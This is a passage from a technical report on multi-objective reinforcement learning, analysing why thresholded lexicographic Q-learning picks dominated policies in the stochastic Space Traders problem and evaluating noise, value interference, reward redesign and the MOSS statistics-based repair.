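In both rows where TLQ fails, it chooses the right two routes in the wrong order, so its policy is dominated. The table also shows that no single threshold makes TLQ return DI, so a user cannot correct the problem by changing the threshold. Separate thresholds at A and B would work, for example 0.88 at A and 0.98 at B, but to set them the user would already have to know that the agent should fly Direct on the way out.

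This trace uses the form of TLQ in which all components of a value follow the action that TLO ranks first. Other forms fail differently. The clipped version of Gábor and colleagues, learning from samples, stores 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792 for Direct at B, because it clips each successful return to 0.88 before averaging. Direct then falls below the threshold on both legs, so the agent learns II, which is too slow. The form that *gTLO* describes assumes the best continuation for each objective separately. At A, it values Direct at (0.9, −5.5), combining the safety of Indirect from B with the speed of Teleport from B. This value meets the threshold, so the agent flies Direct, then flies Direct again from B. The resulting policy, DD, is too risky, with a success rate of only 0.81 (own arithmetic).

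### The value the agent should have required at B

If the outward leg succeeds with probability p and the return leg with probability q, the agent completes the trip with probability p × q. For that probability to reach 0.88, q must be at least 0.88/p.

| Outward route | Success rate needed from B | Routes from B that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.88 / 1 = 0.88 | Indirect, Direct |
| Direct | 0.88 / 0.9 = 0.978 | Indirect |
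| Teleport | 0.88 / 0.85 = 1.035 | none |

After Teleport, the return leg would need a success probability above 1, so no route is safe enough. After Direct, only Indirect is safe enough for the return. TLQ applies the 0.88 threshold after all three outward routes, which is correct only when the outward leg cannot fail (own arithmetic).

The same reasoning works for any state s that the agent visits at most once per episode, if there is no discounting and the rest of the policy stays fixed. Let p be the probability that an episode reaches s. Let P̄ be the average reward on the first objective that the agent has collected when it arrives, and let M be the average first-objective return of the episodes that never reach s. If the agent takes action a in s, the average over all episodes is

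p · [ P̄ + Q₁(s, a) ] + (1 − p) · M

Ding and colleagues compute this average in one of the repairs they tested. Setting it to at least T and solving for the action's value gives the requirement

Q₁(s, a) ≥ [ T − (1 − p) · M ] / p − P̄

In Space Traders, P̄ and M are both 0, because the agent has earned nothing when it reaches B and an episode that misses B has failed. The requirement is then T/p, as in the table. In the earlier example of the smooth and rough roads, p is 0.5 and M is the safety of the smooth road. The rough road must be at least 80% safe if the smooth road is perfectly safe, and at least 90% safe if the smooth road is 90% safe, which is why driving fast was right in one case and wrong in the other (own arithmetic).

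An agent whose running total equals P̄ asks only that Q₁(s, a) be at least T − P̄. It is off by

(1 − p) / p · (T − M)

This error is zero if every episode reaches s, as in the two-step problem. If the episodes that miss s do worse than the threshold on average, the agent's target in s is too low, because the episodes that reach s have to make up the shortfall. If those that miss s do better than the threshold, the target is too high, because their surplus allows a riskier choice in s. At B after a Direct flight, the error is 0.1/0.9 × 0.88 = 0.098, the difference between 0.88 and 0.978 (own arithmetic).

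Knowing the formula would still not guarantee the intended policy, because p and M depend on what the agent does in other states. Suppose an agent corrected its requirement at B but changed only one decision at a time, starting from ID. While it takes Indirect to B, the requirement at B is 0.88 and Direct remains the best return. Indirect is also the only acceptable outward route as long as the agent returns by Direct. Changing both decisions would give DI, but neither change improves the policy by itself, so the agent stays with ID. Starting from DI, the same agent would stay with DI (own arithmetic). The two decisions have to be made together, because an algorithm that improves them one at a time can stop at the dominated policy.

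### What the running total leaves out

Augmenting the state does not solve this in Space Traders, even though the augmented state records which route the agent took to B. The time component of the running total is −12, −6 or 0 on arrival at B, depending on the route, so the table has separate entries for the three cases. But the values are the same in all three, and so is the choice. In each case, the agent adds 0 to the success values and compares them with 0.88. The time already spent adds the same amount to every option, so it does not change their order (own arithmetic).

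The agent would need to know how often its policy fails to reach B and what it earns in those episodes. A running total includes only rewards from the current episode, and in any episode that reaches B, the pirates have not attacked on the way out. This is true whether the total uses actual rewards or the expected rewards that worked in the two-step problem. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that the need to know about failed episodes is incompatible with local decision-making, in which the agent chooses from the values at its current state and the history of its current episode.

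The user in this problem set the limit for the whole round trip. An agent that takes a risk on the way out and then always chooses Direct from B completes fewer round trips than the user asked for. For a user who judges only the rest of the trip, Direct is the best choice from B, because it has a 0.9 chance of success and is the fastest acceptable route. Space Traders therefore has no policy that is optimal from every state, which Tercan and Prabhu's definition requires of an optimal policy (own arithmetic).

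### An earlier example from planning

Planning researchers had described the difficulty more than a decade earlier. Vamplew and colleagues credit the analysis to a 2007 technical report by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, and say that researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had largely overlooked it. *Model-Lite Planning*, a workshop paper by the same three researchers from the same year, contains the same example. In this example, an action with a cost of 1 leads to one of two branches, each with two ways to continue.

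| Branch | Probability | Continuation | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | π₁ | 1.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | π₂ | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | π₃ | 0.75 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | π₄ | 0 | 0 |

Vamplew and colleagues consider a user who wants the lowest cost with at least a 0.6 chance of success. Both plans that use π₄ fall far below this threshold. Combining π₁ and π₃ succeeds with probability 0.8 at a cost of 35, while combining π₂ and π₃ succeeds with probability 0.7 at a cost of 27. The second combination is therefore best, although π₂ alone would fail the threshold.

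An agent that applies 0.6 separately on each branch rejects π₂ and pays 8 more than it needs to. The formula lowers the requirement on branch 1, the opposite of its correction in Space Traders. Episodes on branch 2 succeed 75% of the time under π₃, which is enough by itself to bring the overall rate to 0.6, so the requirement on branch 1 falls to 0 (own arithmetic). The local choice is not dominated this time, because its extra cost brings a higher success rate, but it is more cautious than the user asked for. Local decisions can therefore err in either direction, so a user cannot correct for them by always setting a stricter threshold.

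Bryce and colleagues designed their planner for users who had not yet decided how to trade cost against success. In each state, it keeps every non-dominated value vector instead of a single best one. For each action, it takes every combination of one vector from each possible next state, averages the vectors in each combination using the transition probabilities, and discards the dominated results. In the example, two options on each branch give four complete plans to choose from at the start.

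Applied to Space Traders, this approach would keep all three routes at B and pass DI up to A as one of five non-dominated policies. The user's threshold would then correctly apply at A, and the agent would have to follow the chosen policy from there. Bryce and colleagues let the user choose again at each branch, which makes sense for someone who is still undecided, but a user who applied the 0.88 threshold again at B would switch back to Direct (own arithmetic).

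Some learning algorithms keep sets of vectors in the same way. Vamplew and colleagues found that when transitions were random, an agent using the existing ones could not always determine which action in a later state belonged to the policy it had chosen at the start. The sets also vary in size from state to state, which makes them hard to represent with a standard neural network. The planner assumes known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, and Vamplew and colleagues knew of no attempt to build it into an algorithm that learns the probabilities.

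A more recent algorithm, K-learning (Vincent, 2024), learns without a model and usually finds the best SER policy on these test problems, according to Ding and colleagues. It stores values for entire trajectories instead of states, so its memory use grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Which conditions produce the failure

According to Ding and colleagues, three conditions together cause problems for value-based methods: the user judges average returns (SER), the utility is non-linear (as it is with a threshold), and the environment is stochastic. The failure at B requires random transitions. If only the rewards are random, every episode under a given deterministic policy passes through the same states, so p is 1 at every state the agent visits and the error term disappears.

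TLQ can still succeed when all three conditions hold, as it does for three of the five threshold ranges in Space Traders. It fails only if the error term is also large enough to change which actions pass the threshold, and if the wrongly admitted or rejected action matters for the less important objectives. Space Traders rules out any general guarantee that TLQ finds the intended policy, or even a non-dominated one, when transitions are random. However, one small counterexample cannot show how often TLQ fails in realistic tasks.

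The failure does not affect all earlier work on value-based methods, since many of the algorithms, as Ding and colleagues point out, assume a linear utility, aim at ESR or are restricted to deterministic environments. But the standard test problems could hardly have exposed it. In the first widely used set, three of the four environments were deterministic, and the fourth had a random transition and reward in only one state. A newer collection, MO-Gymnasium, has more randomness, though often only in the starting state. Vamplew and colleagues consider the gap important because they expect the three conditions to occur together in areas such as AI safety.

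### Whether per-episode utility would avoid it

Vamplew and colleagues agree that adopting ESR would remove the technical difficulty, because the failure depends on averaging over episodes and ESR evaluates each episode separately. However, ESR also changes which policy is best. A single trip has a success value of 1 or 0, so a threshold of 0.88 for each episode means that every trip must succeed. Only II ensures this, and it takes 22 units on average, compared with 14.5 for DI. Any other threshold above 0 and up to 1 would have the same effect, so the user could no longer specify how much risk is acceptable.

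Replacing the strict requirement with a penalty K for each failed trip does not help either, because the ESR score is then a weighted sum, as in the four-route example. II is best for K above 90, TI for K between about 67 and 90, and TT for lower K, so DI is never best (own arithmetic).

For a user who cannot accept any failure, II is the right policy and ESR is the right criterion. A user who sets a limit of 0.88 accepts some failure, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that a probability of success fits SER more naturally because it concerns the average over many episodes. SER can also make sense for a single trip, since someone who will travel only once may still want a chance of success of at least 0.88 and, given that, the shortest expected time. The average of a reward that is either 1 or 0 is the probability of getting 1, so DI is the right policy for this traveller too (own arithmetic).

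Vamplew and colleagues use the term ESR less strictly in the planning example. They say ESR would select π₁ and π₃ because each meets the 0.6 threshold by itself. But π₃ fails in a quarter of the episodes that use it, so not all of those episodes meet the threshold. Their description fits TLQ's local rule better than it fits ESR.

### The training runs

In their journal paper, Vamplew and colleagues trained the agent that adds up expected rewards. They again made 20 runs of 20,000 learning episodes each and tested each final policy over 200 episodes. They used a small learning rate of 0.01 to limit noise in the value estimates. Ding and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same settings.

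| Final policy | Meets 0.88 | Runs in the original | Runs in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | yes | 12 | 13 |
| II | yes | 4 | 4 |
| IT | no | 2 | 2 |
| DI (intended) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 19 | 20 |

The printed counts for the original add up to 19, but there were 20 runs. A count of 13 for ID would make the total correct. The replication is also not fully independent, because the three original researchers helped write it.

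ID is by far the most common result in both experiments, which agrees with the hand calculation. Vamplew and colleagues attribute the single DI run to chance. Errors in the estimated values caused the runs that ended in II or IT. When Ding and colleagues let the learning rate fall to zero, all 20 runs ended in ID. More accurate learning therefore makes this agent more consistent but doesn't bring it closer to the intended policy.

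To check that local decision-making was the cause, Ding and colleagues tried an agent that chooses one of the nine complete policies at A and follows it for the whole episode. Every episode starts at A, so this agent can correctly compare average returns with 0.88. With a falling learning rate, it found the best policy in all but one run across all the versions of Space Traders they tested.

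## Errors in value estimates near a threshold

The calculation that leads TLQ to policy ID in Space Traders assumes exact values. A learning agent has only estimates, and in seven of the replication's 20 runs it ended with a different policy. Sampling errors in learned values, called noisy estimates, can push an action across a threshold. They cause failures separately from local decision-making, because they can mislead even an agent that compares whole policies correctly.

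### How an error of 0.03 changes the choice

Suppose success were the only objective. At planet B, the Indirect, Direct and Teleport routes succeed with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.85, so an error of 0.03 in any one estimate leaves Indirect in first place. A larger error could change the order, but Ding and colleagues point out that the resulting loss is limited. If overestimating an inferior action by ε makes it look best, its true value is at most ε below that of the best action, so the agent loses at most ε by taking it. A similar argument holds for a weighted sum of objectives.

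A threshold removes this limit. Teleport's 0.85 is 0.03 below the required 0.88. If the agent overestimates it by 0.03, Teleport meets the threshold and ties with the other routes after clipping, and the agent chooses it because it takes no time. The agent then completes at most 85% of its trips, fewer than the user accepts. Direct's 0.9 is 0.02 above the threshold. If the agent underestimates it by 0.03, Direct falls below the threshold and the agent takes Indirect, which is 2.1 units slower on average (own arithmetic).

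Ding and colleagues give an example with a larger loss. One action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6), and the user's utility is the second component, minus 100 if the first component misses the threshold. The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, which both actions would pass, but the example works for a threshold between 8.5 and 9. Overestimating the second action's first component by 0.5 then makes that action appear to pass. The agent expects a utility of 6 and gets −94, when it could have had 5. A larger penalty would increase the loss even if the error stayed the same, so there is no general bound on the loss.

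Errors of 0.02 or 0.03 are normal in the Space Traders experiments. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, each success moves an estimate at B 1% of the way towards 1, and each failure moves it 1% of the way towards 0. Three failures in a row take Direct from 0.9 to 0.873. Over many episodes, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true success probability q with a standard deviation of about

√[ α / (2 − α) · q(1 − q) ]

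This is 0.021 for Direct and 0.025 for Teleport, so a typical error is about as large as the distance to the threshold (own arithmetic).

These errors explain the unexpected policies in the training runs. An agent that overestimates Teleport at B ends with IT. An agent that underestimates Direct at B chooses Indirect there, and if its values at A are accurate, it chooses Direct at A. The result is DI, the intended policy, which an agent that decides locally can find only through an error. If the agent also underestimates Direct at A, it ends with II (own arithmetic).

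### A late dip that the agent did not correct

Vamplew and colleagues plotted the choices at B during one run that ended in II. They let exploration fall almost to zero in this run, which makes the problem easier to see than in their main experiment.

At first the agent chose almost at random, then it began to favour Direct. At around 8,500 and 9,500 episodes, it briefly preferred Teleport, whose estimate had wrongly risen above 0.88. Both times it learned that Teleport was too risky and went back to Direct. From about episode 12,000 it followed ID, until the estimate for Direct fell below the threshold at around episode 13,500 and the agent switched to Indirect. By then it explored so little that it never flew Direct often enough for the estimate to recover.

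The agent corrected overestimates but not underestimates because it learns only about actions it takes. It keeps taking an action it overestimates, and the results bring the estimate down. But it stops taking an action once the estimate is too low, so that error can last until the end of training.

Once the agent was flying Indirect from B, it could have improved its time by flying Direct from A (DI). But it had estimated the value of Direct at A while it was still flying Direct home from B, when that value was 0.81. Switching to Indirect at B raised the true value to 0.9 (own arithmetic). The agent could discover this only by flying Direct from A again, and it did so too rarely to leave II.

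### Letting the learning rate fall to zero

After every episode of their replication, Ding and colleagues recorded which policy the baseline agent, which adds up expected rewards, would follow if it stopped exploring. At the constant rate of 0.01, this policy changed often and sometimes missed the threshold.

In 20 runs, the learning rate fell linearly to zero, and all of them ended in ID. By episode 15,000, the rate had fallen to a quarter of its starting value, which roughly halves the typical error (this report's calculation). In the plotted run with a falling rate, the agent kept to a single policy from about that point.

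Decaying the rate thus eliminated the one DI run that the constant rate had produced by luck. Ding and colleagues found that decay also made results more consistent for agents with redesigned rewards or global statistics, which they tested as separate repairs.

How well decay works depends on the margin. An agent that simply averages its results needs about 900 tries of Direct to bring the standard error down to half of the 0.02 margin. With a margin of 0.002, it would need about 90,000, because the number of tries grows with the inverse square of the margin. If an action's true value lies exactly on the threshold, no finite number of tries guarantees which side the estimate will fall on (own arithmetic). Decay also cannot remove every error in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table and adds approximation errors. Ding and colleagues expect the problem to be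 worse there.

### Committing to one of nine policies

When the baseline uses a constant learning rate, a wrong result could come from noise, local decision-making or both. We can separate these causes by using the agent that commits at A to one of the nine complete policies. Ding and colleagues call these policies "policy options" because an option in reinforcement learning is a course of action that the agent commits to for several steps.

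This agent would always choose DI if its value estimates were exact. Any other choice must come from an error in those estimates, so Ding and colleagues consider this a cleaner test of noise than the earlier tests.

The table gives the number of trials that ended in each policy.

| Agent | Learning rate | DI (intended) | ID | II | IT | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | constant | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
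| Baseline | decayed | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy options | constant | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy options | decayed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the constant rate, noise alone caused six of the 20 trials to fail. Three ended in IT or TI, which miss the threshold but are faster than DI, so an agent prefers them if it overestimates their success rate. The other three ended in ID or II, which are safe enough but too slow, and which the agent falls back on when it underestimates DI (own arithmetic). Decaying the rate removed all six failures.

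In one trial at the constant rate, the agent preferred DD just before episode 10,000 and again around 18,000. DD completes only 81% of its trips, but a lucky series of successes had raised its estimate above 0.88. The agent spent most of that trial on DI and ended with TI.

The pattern also held in two altered versions of Space Traders. In the version with different travel times, the agent found the best policy in 13 of 20 trials at the constant rate and 19 with decay. In the version with an additional state, it did so in 10 trials at the constant rate and all 20 with decay.

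Policy options are useful for diagnosis but impractical as an algorithm, because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Space Traders has 3² = 9 policies. With three actions and ten states there would be 59,049, and a grid of 100 squares with four moves has about 10⁶⁰ (own arithmetic). The agent also has to try each policy many times to estimate its return. Ding and colleagues note that treating each policy as an arm of a multi-armed bandit (a problem with a single choice per episode) would make learning more efficient but would not reduce the number of arms.

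They speculate that an agent could commit to shorter options and reconsider only in states where the outcome of its next action is certain. That might be practical if few transitions were random. In Space Traders, both decision states have random transitions, so the agent could never reconsider.

### Averages of unlike outcomes

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem with learned vectors besides inaccuracy, which they call value function interference. If an action can lead to several different returns, the agent learns their average. With a non-linear utility, the utility of that average can differ from the utility of every one of those returns.

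The paper's main example is deterministic and has three objectives. The utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the second and third. In the starting state, one action leads to state X and the other to state Y (the paper uses other letters). The agent then chooses one of two final rewards.

| State | Final reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| X | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
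| Y | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| Y | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

The agent should go to X, where both actions give a utility of 9. Q-learning usually breaks such ties at random, so the value of going to X tends towards the average of the two rewards, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. The agent therefore goes to Y, which has an estimated utility of 7, and gets 2 less than it would have at X. This cannot happen when the reward is a single number, because two equally good actions then have the same value, and so does any average of them.

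Interference can therefore occur without random transitions. SER and ESR agree here, so the result is wrong under both criteria. This changes if a single action randomly gives one of the two X rewards. The action's average return has a utility of 5, which is the correct value under SER, but its ESR utility is 9. An agent that prefers a guaranteed (8, −3, −3) is then right under SER but wrong under ESR.

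Vamplew and colleagues tested the deterministic problem over a range of learning rates and exploration levels, running 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination. With random tie-breaking, the agent chose Y in the overwhelming majority of trials across much of this range. Always choosing the lower-numbered of two tied actions reduced the number of wrong results by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials. Always choosing the higher-numbered one reduced it by 1,385, so most of the improvement came from avoiding random tie-breaking rather than from a bias towards the right action.

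Many trials still failed. The suspected cause was that the agent kept switching between the two actions in X as its estimates settled. A further experiment tested this by reducing the first reward of one of those actions by as little as 0.0001. The agent then consistently preferred the other action and found the best policy in almost all trials, even with random tie-breaking. The change did not affect the true advantage of X's better action over Y, so it must have helped by making the learned value of X more accurate.

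Ties do no harm under the form of TLO with a final tie-break, because two vectors tie only if they are identical. Noise near a threshold matters more, because it changes which action the agent prefers. At B in Space Traders, the agent may switch repeatedly between Direct and Indirect. The estimated value of flying Direct from A is then between 0.81 and 0.9, and it reaches the 0.88 threshold only if Indirect has been the preferred return in at least 78% of recent updates, weighted by their influence on the estimate (own arithmetic). Noise at B can therefore make the agent reject the outward leg of DI even while it prefers the correct return leg.

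To fix this, Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of the average. The agent could then work out that both X rewards have a utility of 9. This approach suits ESR directly. Ding and colleagues hope that distributions could also help with SER, but a distribution of the returns from B leaves out the trips that fail before reaching B.

### Values that are all too high

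Q-learning tends to overestimate action values, especially with neural networks. Its update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is more likely to be too high than too low. This may not matter for an agent that maximizes one reward or a weighted sum of rewards, because the order of the actions stays the same if every value is too high by the same amount.

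Adding the same error to every value estimate can change how TLO ranks policies. Vamplew and colleagues demonstrated this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten non-dominated policies. With a threshold of −13 on time, a policy worth 18.5 in treasure and −14 in time misses the threshold by 1 and ranks eighth. Adding 2.5 to every value raises its time to −11.5, which meets the threshold, and the policy then ranks first.

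Overestimating every value by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, here to −15.5. In Space Traders, overestimating every success rate by 0.03 would be equivalent to using a threshold of 0.85, and TLQ would learn IT. A designer who knew the error could raise the threshold to compensate (own arithmetic).

To measure how often such errors matter, Vamplew and colleagues skipped the learning and added errors of up to 5 to the true values of the ten policies. For each size of error, they made 1,000 choices with randomly drawn thresholds or weights. Uniform errors never affected the choices made by weighted sum. Under TLO, even the smallest errors caused many wrong choices, and large errors made almost every choice wrong. A third rule, which minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point, made fewer mistakes than TLO, and its mistakes lost less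 utility.

All three rules did worse when each policy and objective had a separately drawn error than when the errors were uniform and had the same average size. The weighted sum now made mistakes too, but far fewer than TLO. No single change to the threshold can compensate for errors that differ between policies.

This sensitivity does not depend on random transitions, since the test contained no transitions. Vamplew and colleagues chose the errors themselves, so the experiment measures only how TLO responds to overestimation. How much TLQ overestimates values when it learns remains an open question.

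## Two repairs inside Q-learning: new rewards and global statistics

At planet B, the agent has no information about the trips that failed on the way there. Ding and colleagues tried two ways of supplying that information while keeping Q-learning. One puts the risk of failure into the rewards, and the other has the agent keep statistics on all its episodes. Both can find DI, the intended policy in Space Traders, but each fails after a small change to the game. As in the replication, every experiment had 20 runs of 20,000 episodes, with a learning rate that either stayed at 0.01 or fell to zero.

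### A penalty for failed trips

A designer can't change how often pirates attack, but can usually choose the rewards. Ding and colleagues changed only the first objective of Space Traders and kept the routes and times the same. A failure on either leg now gives −1, while completing the trip still gives 1 and reaching B still gives 0. A policy that completes the trip with probability q therefore has an expected return of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the threshold of 0.88 becomes 0.76. The problem is unchanged for a user who compares whole policies, because the nine policies stay in the same order and the same three meet the threshold (own arithmetic).

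The problem is different at B. In the original game, the baseline agent's running total for the first objective was 0 at B whichever way it had come. With the new rewards, Direct from A averages −0.1, because it fails 10% of the time, and Teleport averages −0.15, so the total now depends on the route. The agent adds this total to the values of the three return routes, which are 1, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Route to B | Running total | Sum for Indirect | Sum for Direct | Sum for Teleport | Choice at B |
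|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Direct |
| Direct | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Indirect |
| Teleport | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Indirect |

After an Indirect flight, both Indirect and Direct reach 0.76, and the agent prefers Direct because it is faster. After a Direct flight, only Indirect meets the threshold. The augmented state has separate entries for the three totals, so the agent can learn a different return route for each. At A, it then compares ID at (0.8, −19.9), DI at (0.8, −14.5) and TI at (0.7, −8.5). TI misses the threshold and DI is faster than ID, so the agent chooses DI (own arithmetic).

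### The right policy from the wrong sum

The agent flies Indirect from B because it values DI at 0.9. That policy completes 90% of its trips, so its expected return is actually 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The agent overestimates the return because it adds the full value of the return leg, 1, to the average penalty of −0.1, although only 90% of trips reach that leg. The correct sum is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.

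In general, let p be the probability that the outward leg succeeds and Q the value of a return route. The agent computes

Q − (1 − p)

but the average over all trips is

p · Q − (1 − p)

The agent counts the penalty for failing on the way out correctly, but it doesn't multiply later rewards by p, so it overrates each return route by (1 − p) · Q. With the user's threshold at 0.88, the agent should accept a return route after a Direct flight only if the route succeeds at least 97.8% of the time, but it accepts any that succeeds at least 93% of the time. The mistake does no harm at this threshold because Space Traders has no return route with a success rate between these two figures (own arithmetic).

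It does harm at other thresholds, even in the same two-state game. Suppose the user asks for a success rate of 0.82, which becomes 0.64 on the new scale. The intended policy is TI, which completes 85% of its trips in 8.5 units of time. But after teleporting to B, the agent gets a sum of 0.65 for Direct, which passes the threshold, and takes Direct because it is faster than Indirect. This gives the policy TD, which completes only 76.5% of its trips. At A, where the agent's values are correct, it sees this and rejects Teleport. It rejects Direct at A for a similar reason and ends with IT, which is just as safe as TI but 3.5 units slower.

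The same thing happens with the new rewards at every threshold above 0.765 and up to 0.825. With the original rewards, TLQ learned a dominated policy at every threshold above 0.765 and up to 0.9, so the new rewards narrow the range of failures but don't eliminate it (own arithmetic).

### One extra state

Ding and colleagues tested the new rewards only at the 0.88 threshold. They then added a third state, C, to the game. When a Direct flight from A fails, the ship now passes through C, and the −1 comes one step later, when the episode ends. DI is still the intended policy. The table gives the number of runs that ended in each policy.

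| Version, with new rewards | Learning rate | DI (intended) | ID | II | IT | TI | DD | TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | constant | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two states | decayed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three states | constant | 0 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three states | decayed | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two states, the repair works as calculated when the learning rate falls to zero. With a constant rate, the agent found DI in half the runs, compared with one in 20 under the original rewards, but Ding and colleagues note that the wrong results were also more varied than before. The new scale doesn't reduce the effect of noisy estimates, because it doubles both DI's margin above the threshold, from 0.02 to 0.04, and the gap between a trip's outcomes, from 1 to 2, which doubles the typical error (own arithmetic).

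With three states, the agent never found DI. The steps from A to B and from A to C both give 0 on the first objective, so Direct from A again has an average immediate reward of 0. An agent that reaches B by flying Direct has never been in C, so its total doesn't include the penalty. It compares 1, 0.8 and 0.7 with 0.76, as it does after an Indirect flight, and chooses Direct.

The agent does learn about the penalty at A, because Q-learning carries later rewards back to earlier states. Its value for flying Direct from A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62 (own arithmetic), which is correct for the policy DD and below the threshold. So the agent flies Indirect to B and ends with ID. Its tables contain the information, but in an entry it does not use when it decides at B.

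A designer who knew about C could fix this version by moving the penalty to the step into C, which would restore the sums of the two-state game. This requires knowing at which step failure becomes certain. If a ship in C had some chance of escape, the right penalty would also depend on that chance and on what the agent does in C (own arithmetic). Ding and colleagues conclude that a suitable reward design may be difficult or impossible to find in general. Their counterexample refutes only one simple rule, which gives a penalty of 1 for every transition to a failed end state. It doesn't show that some problem has no suitable rewards, but a designer who must work out the intended policy before placing the penalties gains little from the repair.

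### Statistics on all episodes

The second repair leaves the rewards as they were and changes how the agent values an action. Ding and colleagues call it Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS). Besides its action values, the agent keeps these records:

- the number of episodes so far, and their average return E;
- for each state s, the number of episodes that visited s at least once, and their average return E(s);
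- for each state s, the average reward P̄(s) that the agent has collected by the time it arrives there.

All the averages are vectors with one component per objective. Dividing the two counts gives p(s), the share of episodes that visit s. From these records, the agent estimates the average return M(s) of the episodes that miss s:

M(s) = [ E − p(s) · E(s) ] / (1 − p(s))

It then values each action a in s by

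U(s, a) = p(s) · [ P̄(s) + Q(s, a) ] + (1 − p(s)) · M(s)

and applies TLO to U instead of to its local values. If every episode so far has visited s, the agent uses P̄(s) + Q(s, a), as the baseline does. The formula for U is the average over all episodes from which the required value at B followed in the analysis of Space Traders, so it includes exactly the failed trips that the running total leaves out.

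Suppose the agent mostly flies Direct to B, so that p(B) is 0.9. Trips that miss B earn 0 on the first objective, so M(B) is 0. Returning by Indirect scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which meets the threshold of 0.88. The other two return routes score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which are both too low. At A, which every episode visits, the agent compares II, DI and TI, and DI is the fastest that meets the threshold (own arithmetic).

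MOSS ended with DI in 15 of 20 runs at the constant learning rate. The other five ended with policies that miss the threshold, three with IT and two with TI. With a decayed learning rate, all 20 runs ended with DI. In the run that Ding and colleagues plotted, the agent stayed with DI from about episode 15,000.

### The same game with the times swapped

To test MOSS further, Ding and colleagues swapped the times of the two legs. The success rates stay the same, but flying Direct now saves far more time on the way back than on the way out.

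| Leg | Indirect | Direct | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, average time | 10 | 7.9 | 0 |
| B to A, average time | 12 | 5.5 | 0 |

ID now takes 15.5 units on average and DI takes 18.7. Both complete 90% of their trips, so ID dominates DI and is the intended policy.

MOSS never found ID. With a constant learning rate, its results were the same as in the original game, with 15 runs ending in DI, three in IT and two in TI. With a decaying learning rate, all 20 runs ended in DI. More accurate values led the agent to learn the wrong policy consistently, as they did for the baseline in the original game.

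Ding and colleagues trace the failure to p(B). Under ID, every trip reaches B, so p(B) should be 1 and Direct should keep its full value of 0.9 there. But the agent counts visits over all its episodes, including those in which it explored other outward routes. Direct passes at B only if 0.9 × p(B) is at least 0.88, so p(B) must be at least 0.978. An agent that chooses its outward route at random reaches B in (1 + 0.9 + 0.85) / 3 = 91.7% of episodes, which lowers Direct's value to 0.825. Even an agent that normally flies Indirect to B would reject Direct there if 18% of its outward flights had been exploratory, split evenly between Direct and Teleport, because p(B) would be 0.9775 (own arithmetic).

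Early in training, when the agent explores most, it therefore learns to fly Indirect from B. Given that choice, the fastest acceptable way out from A is Direct, so the agent settles on DI. From then on, p(B) stays close to 0.9, even when the agent stops exploring. Decaying the learning rate cannot correct p(B) either, because the agent calculates it from plain counts since the first episode, without using the learning rate (own arithmetic).

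Plain TLQ would have solved this version, because it tends towards ID whenever Direct is faster than Indirect on the return leg. The redesigned rewards would also lead to ID here, because they let the agent compare ID with DI at A (own arithmetic). MOSS therefore solves one version of the game but fails on another that plain TLQ solves by accident. A user who doesn't already know on which leg to take the risk has no basis for choosing between the two algorithms.

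### Separating exploration from the statistics

One remedy is to keep exploratory episodes out of the statistics. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022), the thesis behind the later paper, tests a two-phase form of MOSS that does this. In the data-gathering phase, the agent follows its current best policy without exploring and collects the statistics from scratch. In the learning phase, it explores and updates its action values while the statistics stay fixed. The two phases alternate until training ends.

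The change creates a new problem because, during the learning phase, the agent can enter a state that its current policy never visits. In such a state p(s) is 0, so the formula gives every action the same value U, and the agent has no reason to avoid a dominated one. Ding therefore put a small lower limit on p(s) in the formula. The designer also has to choose the lengths of the two phases, and the thesis offers no method for this beyond trial and error.

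At the constant learning rate, the two-phase agent found DI in 13 of 20 runs of the original game, slightly fewer than the simpler form. Six runs ended in ID and one in II. In the game with swapped times, it found the intended ID in only six runs, and DI remained the most common result. The thesis reports 15 runs for DI, but that and the six for ID add up to more than the 20 runs. The later paper mentions this variant only in a footnote, as an attempt that did not overcome the problem.

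Ding suggests that the agent gathers its data under the policy it currently believes to be best, which need not be the intended one, and so becomes trapped. The formula for U makes the trap visible. Substituting the expression for M(s) and simplifying gives

U(s, a) = E + p(s) · [ P̄(s) + Q(s, a) − E(s) ]

This is the average return of the agent's current behaviour, adjusted for a change of action in state s alone. MOSS therefore checks, at each state, whether changing that one decision would improve the current policy. In Space Traders, an agent that improves one decision at a time can stop at either ID or DI, because the statistics gathered under each policy favour keeping it. This holds in both versions of the game, since the threshold test does not use the times (own arithmetic). With noise-free statistics, the agent would keep whichever of the two policies it reached first.

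### Decisions that have to change together

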